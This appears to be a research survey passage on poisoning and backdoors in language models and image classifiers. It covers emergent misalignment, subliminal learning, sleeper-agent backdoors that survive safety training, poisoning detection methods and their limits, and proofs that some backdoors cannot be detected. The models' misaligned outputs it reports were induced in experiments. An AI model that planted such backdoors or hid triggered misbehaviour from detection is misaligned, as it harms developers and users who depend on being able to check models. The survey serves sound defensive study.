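Al Mamun and colleagues' results are too weak to support their claim to have bypassed differential privacy. They compared the model's loss on each candidate number with its loss on slightly different numbers. The true number ranked first only in runs with so little noise that ε was infinite, so there was no privacy guarantee to bypass. At an ε of 10, it was only somewhere in the top 100 candidates, and its score was below the average for the wrong ones. That model was also much worse at predicting text than one trained with almost no noise, so the experiment does support the view that the defence harms performance. The attacker in these runs had also changed the training procedure as well as the data.

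Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training records, but it does not protect a system prompt or a customer's document that a backdoored model receives after training.

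## Whether a poisoned dataset has one predictable effect

The same method of stealing fine-tuning data worked far better for Zhang, Sun and colleagues than for Furukawa and Oprea, who tried it on different questions. Such results complicate classifying attacks by effect, because the effect may depend on the whole training run and not only on the poison.

Cinà and colleagues' formulas leave this problem out, since they treat θ* as if training on D and P always led to the same weights. A fuller version is

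θ* = T(D ∪ P, θ₀, s)

T is the whole training procedure, including any later stages. θ₀ is the set of initial weights, and s is the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. The attacker often chooses only P. Critics of classifying attacks by effect can point to experiments in which the same P led to quite different model behavior when something else changed.

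### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on programming tasks in which the assistant always wrote insecure code and never warned the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). An attacker who only wanted a coding assistant that writes insecure code would also have caused this broader misbehaviour.

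A second dataset contained the same insecure answers, but its users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Models trained on it seemed fine. Betley and colleagues suggested that only the first dataset implies a malicious assistant.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions used to measure it. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the original misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect appeared again when they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o. They also tested 12 open models, training each with two random seeds. Only two of these became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned with only one of the two seeds, so whether the dataset had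 the effect on them depended on chance.

The effect also depended on when the developer stopped training. Seven of these training runs produced misalignment, and in five of them, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, with one training recipe throughout. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and scored each as

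Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always does it. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ran from 0.565 for one model to 0.001 for another. Part of the highest score may reflect lost competence, and the lowest may be due to an unusual architecture that the training method barely reached. Even without those two models, the scores range from 0.079 to 0.306. Model size did not explain the differences, but the largest of the eight had 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment.

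Data with no malicious content can have a similar effect. In *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences led to misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately misaligned code. A developer therefore can't conclude from a rate of 5% that anyone poisoned the data. The effect may also be temporary. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a misaligned model with 14 billion parameters went back to behaving well after about 40 good examples.

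### Clean data that turns poison into a backdoor

Developers nearly always mix bad data with a lot of good data, which can leave a model misaligned only on prompts that resemble the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of mixing with a dataset of recipes. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and every other recipe was normal. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers reworded a question about boredom on a road trip to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

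They got a similar result by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned in the standard test, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers laid out like code. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations left only 0.41% of answers misaligned with the code layout and almost none without it.

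This attack is hard to classify by effect because its class depends on what the developer happened to mix with the attacker's examples. The insecure code alone makes a model misbehave without a trigger, but the same code diluted with other data produces something very like a backdoor.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found poisoned data that had almost no effect until they added clean data. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of prompts that contained the name and to none of the others. Extra training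 on the poisoned lists alone didn't make the model answer in German.

Their explanation is a simple regression model. Stripped down, it scores how strongly the student shows the trait:

score = a × task + b × trigger

Here "task" is 1 if the prompt asks for a list of numbers and 0 if it doesn't, and "trigger" is 1 if the prompt contains the name. Every poisoned example has both, so the data require only that a + b = 1. Regularisation, the pressure in training towards simple solutions, puts most of the weight on a. A new prompt that contains the name but doesn't ask for a list of numbers scores only b, which is small, so the student answers in English. The clean examples have the task but neither the name nor the trait, so they push a towards 0 and b towards 1, and the name alone is then enough to produce the trait.

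They saw the same thing in an image classifier, in an experiment similar to the one with the painted roof. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The trained network misread other digits with the patch as 7 9.8% of the time. This rate rose to 60.5% after they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch.

The pattern has exceptions, such as a smaller model that learned to answer in German from poisoned lists alone once there were 100,000 of them. Still, anyone who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone could easily wrongly conclude that it is safe.

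### Triggers and behaviour that are not in the data

Betley and colleagues' later paper on "weird generalization" and "inductive backdoors" (2025) describes models that generalize from their training data in ways nobody would guess by reading it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 obsolete bird names from an 1838 book, and the model took on a 19th-century persona in conversations about other things. Clarke and colleagues report that the effect was much weaker in open models, but in their own tests adding clean data again strengthened it. Qwen3-8B showed the persona in 8.1% of responses to the trigger after training on 600 examples that repeated the old names in answer to reworded requests. Adding 20,000 examples with modern bird names raised this to 71.9%.

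In another experiment, researchers mixed 3,000 ordinary training examples with 90 whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography. Each of the 90 was innocuous by itself, and all of them shared an unusual formatting instruction. The trained model normally behaved as ChatGPT. Dubiński and colleagues found that with the formatting instruction, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. A reviewer could have read every example without seeing this behaviour, because the model had to infer it.

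A model can also respond to triggers that were not in its training data. Dubiński and colleagues tried to suppress the persona with an inoculation prompt, an instruction added during training that makes the odd answers seem expected. This mostly worked when no such instruction was present at test time. But other instructions that shared a few words with the inoculation prompt brought the persona back, including one that meant the opposite. One harmless instruction brought it back in 0% of responses from some models and 90% from others, although the models differed only in their random seed. Nobody chose these instructions as triggers, whereas a backdoor is supposed to respond to a feature that the attacker chose.

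Deliberate backdoors can spread in a similar way. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the ordinary trigger worked 92.0% of the time on variants absent from the poison and 92.2% of the time on variants in it. The attack in *Lilith* (2026) installs a backdoor with one trigger and later activates it with a family of others.

### Subliminal learning

The German experiment builds on work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who found that traits can pass between models through data that looks unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. The student often names cats when asked about its favourite animal.

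Cloud and colleagues explain this by a shared starting point. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training inputs change when the weights change. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, and a training step that shrinks the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between that step and the teacher's direction is

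Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This is never negative, for any inputs. Copying the teacher on lists of numbers therefore tends to make the student more like the teacher in general, including in its fondness for cats. If the two models started from very different weights, Δ is not small and the argument no longer holds.

Preferences pass from teacher to student much more reliably when both models start from the same weights, though this isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, paired small models that differed in their starting weights, data or architecture. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only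 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. If an attacker relies on this channel, the same lists could therefore poison one developer's model but have no harmful effect on nearly all others.

A poisoned dataset's effect also depends on the training method. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also weakened when the system prompt changed. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

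*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this. Nief and colleagues had not tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. When Feng, Springer and colleagues did so, the effect simply got stronger as the rank fell. On the same 25,800 lists, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Much larger amounts of data could produce the effect even in full training, and Tang and colleagues produced it that way in a small model. So "artifact" is too strong, but training a low-rank add-on instead of all the weights, as developers often do to save money, can still determine whether the trait gets through.

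It may be possible to predict which traits will transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect through steering vectors, which are fixed shifts added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Traits that the teacher's vector could not bring out directly, such as a love of raccoons, did not transfer through numbers either. Tang and colleagues found that this relationship disappeared once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference, so measuring that preference, which takes less work, might predict transfer as well. Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions.

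### Behaviour that outlasts later training

Later training is also part of T. In "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that three kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour reliably in that study: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Adversarial training sometimes made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour. "Sleeper Agents" does not show that models become deceptive on their own, since the researchers trained the behaviour into them.

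*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a likely reason why safety training can fail to remove a triggered behavior. The model already behaves safely without the trigger, so the training has nothing to correct and doesn't change the weights that produce the behavior.

Results since then are more mixed. Among the pre-training attacks described earlier, the gibberish backdoor survived clean training, but the one meant to remove refusals did not. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* attributes part of the variation to the form of the poison. Clean conversations can overwrite a response learned from examples of the behaviour, but clean training never contradicts an association learned from documents that state the link between trigger and behaviour as a fact.

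Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tracked backdoors through 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B. They simulated a defender who doesn't know the original trigger and so installs a second, known backdoor to try to disrupt the first. This step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Another 15% survived intact and 10% survived in part. In the remaining 19%, the old trigger still worked but now set off the new backdoor's action. Training away the known backdoor then removed nearly all the backdoors that survived. When the researchers had installed the original backdoors in groups of two to four, the first step erased only 36% of them.

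### How much is predictable

Defenders of the effect-based scheme can fairly reply that most of these surprises were effects nobody intended. Researchers who know the model and aim for a particular behaviour usually produce it. Huang and colleagues installed their backdoors with a success rate of about 100%, and the backdoors did not activate without the trigger. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack worked at every model size tested with 250 documents. A competent attacker can also test an attack on a public model first, with clean data mixed in.

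Even the side effects follow some rules. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the model fitted the narrow data more closely, and that different learning-rate schedules did little to change this. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one field and measured how often the same fault appeared in other fields. Under a wide range of training settings, the results fell close to a line:

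Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the rate of the fault in the field the model was trained on, and q is the rate in another field. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Each pair of fields has its own α and β, but the same values fit models of different makes and sizes fairly well. When the researchers fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. One model was an exception on one pair of fields, with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. Training only the last few layers also lowered the slope for unsafe advice.

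This is decent evidence that the effects are not arbitrary, but it doesn't let anyone predict them from the dataset alone, because p is measured on the trained model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither human annotators nor leading language models could reliably identify the signals that cause unintended behaviour, and proposes methods for estimating the risk before training. For now, a class is easier to defend as a range of outcomes under stated conditions, such as "obeys the trigger in at least four of five training runs on this model", than as a fixed property of the data.

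### Three repairs

Sorting by intended effect deals well with chance, because an attack with the painted mark is still an attempted backdoor even if an unlucky seed spoils it. But it requires knowing what the attacker wanted. The attacker knows this before training starts, while an investigator may learn it years later from a confession or an intercepted message, or never. The poison itself can be a poor clue, since a list of old bird names doesn't suggest any goal. Sorting by intended effect also leaves out the aesthetic preferences that misaligned a model by accident, and any effects of an attack that the attacker didn't intend. Whether an attacker should answer for that extra damage depends partly on what was foreseeable.

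Classifying an attack by its measured effect requires no theory about the attacker, but it does require a trained model, an unpoisoned one for comparison, and questions that bring out the behaviour. It therefore can't be done before training, and may come much later if the behaviour is hidden. The choice of questions can also change the class. GPT-4o trained on data with 20% insecure code would be classed as harmless in the standard test but as backdoored in the test with the code layout. A single score can also hide differences in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one specific behaviour differed by more than 0.20.

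A measurement can also become outdated, since training on 40 good examples or adding a second backdoor may change the result. It should therefore be reported with the model version, the tests and the number of training runs. Several runs would be much better than one, but developers are unlikely to retrain a frontier model five times just to classify an attack.

The remaining repair is to record access and effect as separate entries. It seems the best of the three because the developer can fill in either entry without knowing the other. The developer of the vehicle classifier can write "website that changed owners last spring" under access before training and leave the effect blank. If tests later show that the model classifies marked vehicles as civilian, the developer can add that effect and revise it after the next round of training. If the tests show nothing, the access entry is still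 worth keeping, because the same 500 photographs might work on another model or in another mixture of training data.

Two entries are less convenient for anyone who needs a single label, such as a statistician counting attacks. They also leave open whether the second entry should record the measured effect or the one the attacker intended. The measured effect is safer because the developer can check it. If the attacker's intention becomes known, it can be added as a note, with the evidence for it.

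## How far poisoning and its effect can be detected

A developer can record an attack's effect only after someone has found it. If nobody tests the vehicle classifier on a photograph with the roof mark, its "effect" entry could stay blank for years even though the backdoor works. The effect-based scheme can't classify an attack whose effect is undetected, so its value depends partly on how good detection is.

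A developer may want to know whether the data is poisoned, whether the finished model is poisoned, what the model would do, or who was responsible. Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the number lists were poisoned, yet a model trained on them alone behaved normally. A scan can show that a model reacts oddly to some phrase without revealing the worst behavior the phrase triggers. A developer couldn't tell from either finding who was responsible.

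The checks a defender can run also depend on access to the training data and the model's weights. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when they apply. Before training, a developer can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can favour the more reliable examples or limit the influence of the rest. After training, the usual methods need the model's weights and a small set of clean data. A customer who uses a model only through a web service has neither the training data nor the weights.

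### Filtering a billion documents

Provenance checks, such as the image fingerprints described earlier, compare data with records of where it came from, who supplied it and whether it has changed since. Content filters score each document for signs of poison, such as odd wording or a label that doesn't fit. Hershkovitz warns that these tools work poorly when the attacker has designed the poison to look valid.

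Even a very good filter has trouble with rare poison. Suppose a training set of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. The share of flagged documents that are poisoned is then

(250 × 0.99) / (250 × 0.99 + 999,999,750 × 0.001) ≈ 248 / 1,000,248 ≈ 0.025%

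The filter flags about 248 poisoned documents along with a million clean ones, so about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. A person reading one a minute would need more than eight years of full-time work to read them all, and might still not recognise the poison.

Counting the flagged documents wouldn't even show the developer whether there had been an attack. If the filter's errors are independent, the number of clean documents it flags will vary by about 1,000 between datasets of this size, so an extra 248 wouldn't stand out.

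But the developer can delete all the flagged documents without reading them. This removes 0.1% of the data and leaves two or three poisoned documents, far too few for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which failed even with 100. The filter therefore protects well against an attack, even though its flags are very poor evidence that one has occurred.

However, the filter has to catch 99% of poison that the developer has never seen. An attacker who knows the catch rate can also send more poisoned documents, and 25,000 would leave 250 after filtering. The deleted clean documents may also matter out of proportion to their number. Filters tend to flag unusual text, some of which may be the only accurate text on a rare subject.

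### Outliers in a model's internal representations

Poisoned examples that look ordinary to a person may still stand out inside a model. A classifier turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, before it settles on a label. A marked tank labelled "civilian" has the shape of a tank as well as the mark, so its representation may lie some way from those of real civilian vehicles. Tran and colleagues (2018) used this idea in a method called spectral signatures:

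1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation rᵢ of each.
3. Subtract their average, r̄, and find the direction v in which the representations vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores and train again.

The method works if the poison causes much of the variation. Let ε be the poisoned share of the examples with one label, and d the distance between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one. The poison adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between those averages. If 500 of the 50,000 photographs labelled "civilian" are poisoned, ε is 1%, and d must be about ten standard deviations of the clean photographs for the poison to add as much variance as they already have. For 250 documents in a billion, d would have to be about 2,000 standard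 deviations, so the method needs either a smaller set of suspect documents or a much larger share of poison.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested spectral signatures against eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They measured the model's accuracy on images with the trigger, which is low when the backdoor works. In one attack, which poisoned 5% of the data and used correct-looking labels, spectral signatures raised this accuracy from 42% to 86%, practically removing the backdoor. In another, which poisoned 1.5% of the data and used false labels, accuracy rose only from 20% to 31%.

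Their own method did better on the hard cases. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and define strength by how much one more example changes the model:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average score on examples that have the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. Adding a picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while adding one more picture with grass in it changes very little. The researchers estimated feature strengths by training 100,000 classifiers on random parts of the data, then deleted the examples that seemed to share the strongest feature. In all eight tests, accuracy on triggered images rose to between 83% and 85%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

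This method nearly failed when the training set contained a large amount of poison. In one test, half of the training set contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength fell to almost zero. Training on 30% of the data instead solved the problem. An older method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better than this one in six of the eight tests, though much worse in one. It is also impractical to train a large language model 100,000 times to check its data.

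### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the finished model but not its training data can try to work out the trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each label t, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to any clean photograph x, by minimising the average of

L( f((1 − m)x + mp), t ) + λ|m|

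Here p is the patch's pattern, m is a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, |m| is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much weight that size gets. The patch has to cover much of the picture for an ordinary label, but a small patch is enough for a label with a backdoor because the classifier has already learned a shortcut to that label. The defender flags any label whose patch is much smaller than those for the other labels.

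This comparison needs many labels, so it would be useless on a classifier with only "military" and "civilian". It also assumes a small trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues made a backdoor from pictures of hats, which violates that assumption without looking suspicious.

Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) tested PICCOLO, a method that proposes likely trigger strings, on language models whose backdoors required up to ten strings to appear together. When the rule involved one or two strings, a defender trained on PICCOLO's proposals learned it as easily as one given correct answers. With three to eight strings, the defender generally needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

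Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for triggers in the training data a model has memorised. Backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples especially well, and prompting them with the formatting markers that normally surround a chat can make them output those examples. The scanner picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A true trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less random. Partial or misspelled triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

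*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. When the backdoor made the model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, the scanner found a working trigger in most but not all of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

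Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. If a public hub held 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, and the true rate of false alarms were 1%, the scanner would flag about nine backdoored models and 100 clean ones. This is much less serious than the problem with documents, because the scanner also supplies a candidate trigger. Anyone can put that string in a prompt and check how the model responds, so ruling out a false alarm may take only a few minutes.

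Other methods find only part of the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examines a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model, and ranks one piece of the trigger phrase as the most likely candidate in the whole vocabulary. But recovery failed on all 16 models when the attacker knew the method and adapted to it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the backdoor. For a model that drops its safety rules when given certain lines of Shakespeare, the method turned up the idea of role-playing an archaic character. That is a useful lead for an investigator, but it doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model.

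Most of these tests use a fixed output because it is easy to recognise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares fine-tuned models with the originals, adds a harder case in which the model answers normally but inserts a fact about whales when the trigger is present. A hostile slant in an otherwise accurate summary would probably be even harder to detect.

### Probes on internal activations

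A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers passing through it as it processes a prompt. The simplest kind is linear:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, and w and b are values the defender fits in advance. To choose w, the defender can take pairs of prompts that differ in some relevant respect, subtract the activations for one from those for the other, and average the differences. The defender then computes the score for each new prompt and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

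*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that such probes detected when researchers' "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Some of the probes were built from generic prompt pairs that contained no information about the trigger.

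This result is impressive, but the probe has a narrower use than a scanner because it reacts only when a prompt contains the trigger. A developer who tests a model before release without using the trigger will see nothing. In use, if only one prompt in a million contained the trigger, even a small false-alarm rate would produce many false alarms for every real one. Researchers also installed these models' backdoors on purpose, and a backdoor from another training process might leave different traces.

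*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. The trigger's signal travelled through the network separately from the activations that normally represent a text's language, so a defender monitoring those activations would have missed it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar backdoors with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations down into simpler features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly, but suppressing them didn't necessarily stop the behaviour. Other features did control it, and activating some of those made the model change language without any trigger. A defender who found such a feature could learn a backdoor's effect without knowing its trigger.

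### Results for each class of attack

The scanners and most of the probes are for backdoors. Indiscriminate poisoning hardly needs them, because ordinary tests show the damage.

Targeted poisoning has no trigger to reconstruct, so a developer has to test the model on the affected subject. This is easy if the developer already suspects a particular subject, such as a medicine or a type of lorry, but close to impossible otherwise.

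Some privacy attacks are easier to detect than others. A search for near-identical pictures should find the mislabelled copies of the secret photograph, along with any correctly labelled copy the developer had. The questions and answers that Furukawa and Oprea used to extract other contributors' data have no such obvious flaw.

| Class | Best available check | Result | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
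| Worse overall | Ordinary performance tests | The attack lowers the score by design | A comparable clean model |
| Wrong on chosen inputs | Tests on the affected subject | General benchmarks missed the medical errors in Alber and colleagues' experiment | A good guess at the subject |
| Obeys a trigger | Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models found, no false alarms on 13 | The model's weights |
| Obeys a trigger | Probes on activations | AUROC above 99% on researchers' own models | A prompt with the trigger |
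| Gives up information | Planted records, search for duplicates | Ordinary tests show almost nothing | The training data |

Detection results are strongest for simple backdoors, the kind researchers build most often. They are much weaker evidence that a model has no targeted errors.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods can fail against a clever enough attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for an attacker who trains the model. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

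In the first construction, the company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier checks whether part of each application is a valid signature on the rest, and if it is, the backdoor activates. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, even with full access to the weights. The bank might still notice the signature check if it inspected the classifier, since this construction does not hide it.

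Their second construction is invisible even to someone who examines all the weights and all the training data. It applies to a simple network whose output is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and then learns only the weights wᵢ. A malicious trainer picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which changes its sign:

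cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

The sum also changes sign, which flips the classifier's answer. The company used the normal training algorithm and left the training data unchanged, tampering only with the source of random numbers.

To find this backdoor, a test must distinguish the doctored vectors from random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can do this if certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problem is to find approximately the shortest step from one point to another. They also give a version for another simple network, which instead assumes that it is hard to find a hidden pattern in noisy data.

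The backdoor proof appears to still stand after Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for lattice problems in November 2026. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) distinguishes structured lattices, whose special algebraic properties make cryptography faster, from generic ones. The new algorithm exploits that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. The proof assumes only that the problem is hard on arbitrary lattices, so an attack on a special family doesn't contradict that assumption.

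Even for structured lattices, the algorithm has an advantage only at enormous sizes. Its running time grows as n^O(log n), where n is the size of the structured parts, which is much slower than exponential growth. But for the smallest of the current US standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

### Why the proof doesn't cover a data poisoner

The company in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof trains the model, so it can add a signature check or choose the random numbers. An outsider who contributes 500 photographs can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues note that poisoned data would probably not give an undetectable backdoor, because of defences such as spectral signatures.

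Kaneko turns this into a theorem. Let V(x) = 1 if the input x contains the trigger and V(x) = 0 if it doesn't. A data poisoner can only supply a set S of examples labelled according to V, not write V into the model, so training has to learn V from S. If the attack works, a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn V too. If no efficient procedure can learn V, training can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

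Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy rule, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Both sets of models stayed at about 50% on this rule, no better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

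The theorem is of limited help to a defender because it assumes access to examples of triggered inputs, which the developer usually lacks. Kaneko suggests getting them from deliberate testing or from investigations after an incident. The theorem also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key, and it doesn't make a trigger such as the roof mark any easier to find in the first place.

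In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask under what conditions a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In their game, the attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one input and the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. The attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

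If the function belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, the defender can detect the trigger. The defender labels many random inputs with the suspect function and trains a new function on them. Those inputs almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the new function lacks the backdoor, and the two functions will probably disagree on the trigger. Some classes, such as decision trees of moderate size, are easier to defend than to learn. But if the attacker can choose any program of reasonable size, cryptographic scrambling can hide the change from every efficient defender.

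That last result again assumes an attacker who chooses the function directly. The positive results have a weakness too, because they assume random triggers, which real attackers don't use. They don't cover an attacker who chooses an ordinary phrase that appears in many user requests, as in the agent experiments.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Khaddaj and colleagues have a more basic objection to backdoor detection, which is that a trigger is just a feature that predicts a label. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". The trained model then tended to classify other animals wearing hats as cats. A person checking the cat photographs would have found that all of them were correctly labeled, including those with hats.

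A model can have backdoors even if nobody poisoned its training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on ImageNet, a large standard image set, label the picture "tennis ball". Adding antlers to another animal makes a model trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to call it a deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor.

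Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must rely on some assumption about the data or the attack. They support this with convincing examples, but not a formal proof. Spectral signatures rely on poisoned examples having distinct representations inside the model, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small. Other defences rely on poisoned examples not improving the model's performance on clean ones. Each defence can fail when its assumption is false.

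This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer an attack from its effect. If a scanner finds that antlers change the label, it has correctly described the model, and the developer may well want to fix it, but the finding is a false alarm as evidence of poisoning. The hats differ from the antlers in that somebody added them, which only the history of the data can show.

### Avoiding the worst case

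Defenders can reply that they don't have to detect every possible attack, because they can prevent some. A developer who trains the model in-house, with trustworthy random numbers, rules out both of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. A bank that outsources training to another company could supply the random numbers and demand a cryptographic proof that the company used them and followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes the company much more computing than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help if the company also designs the procedure.

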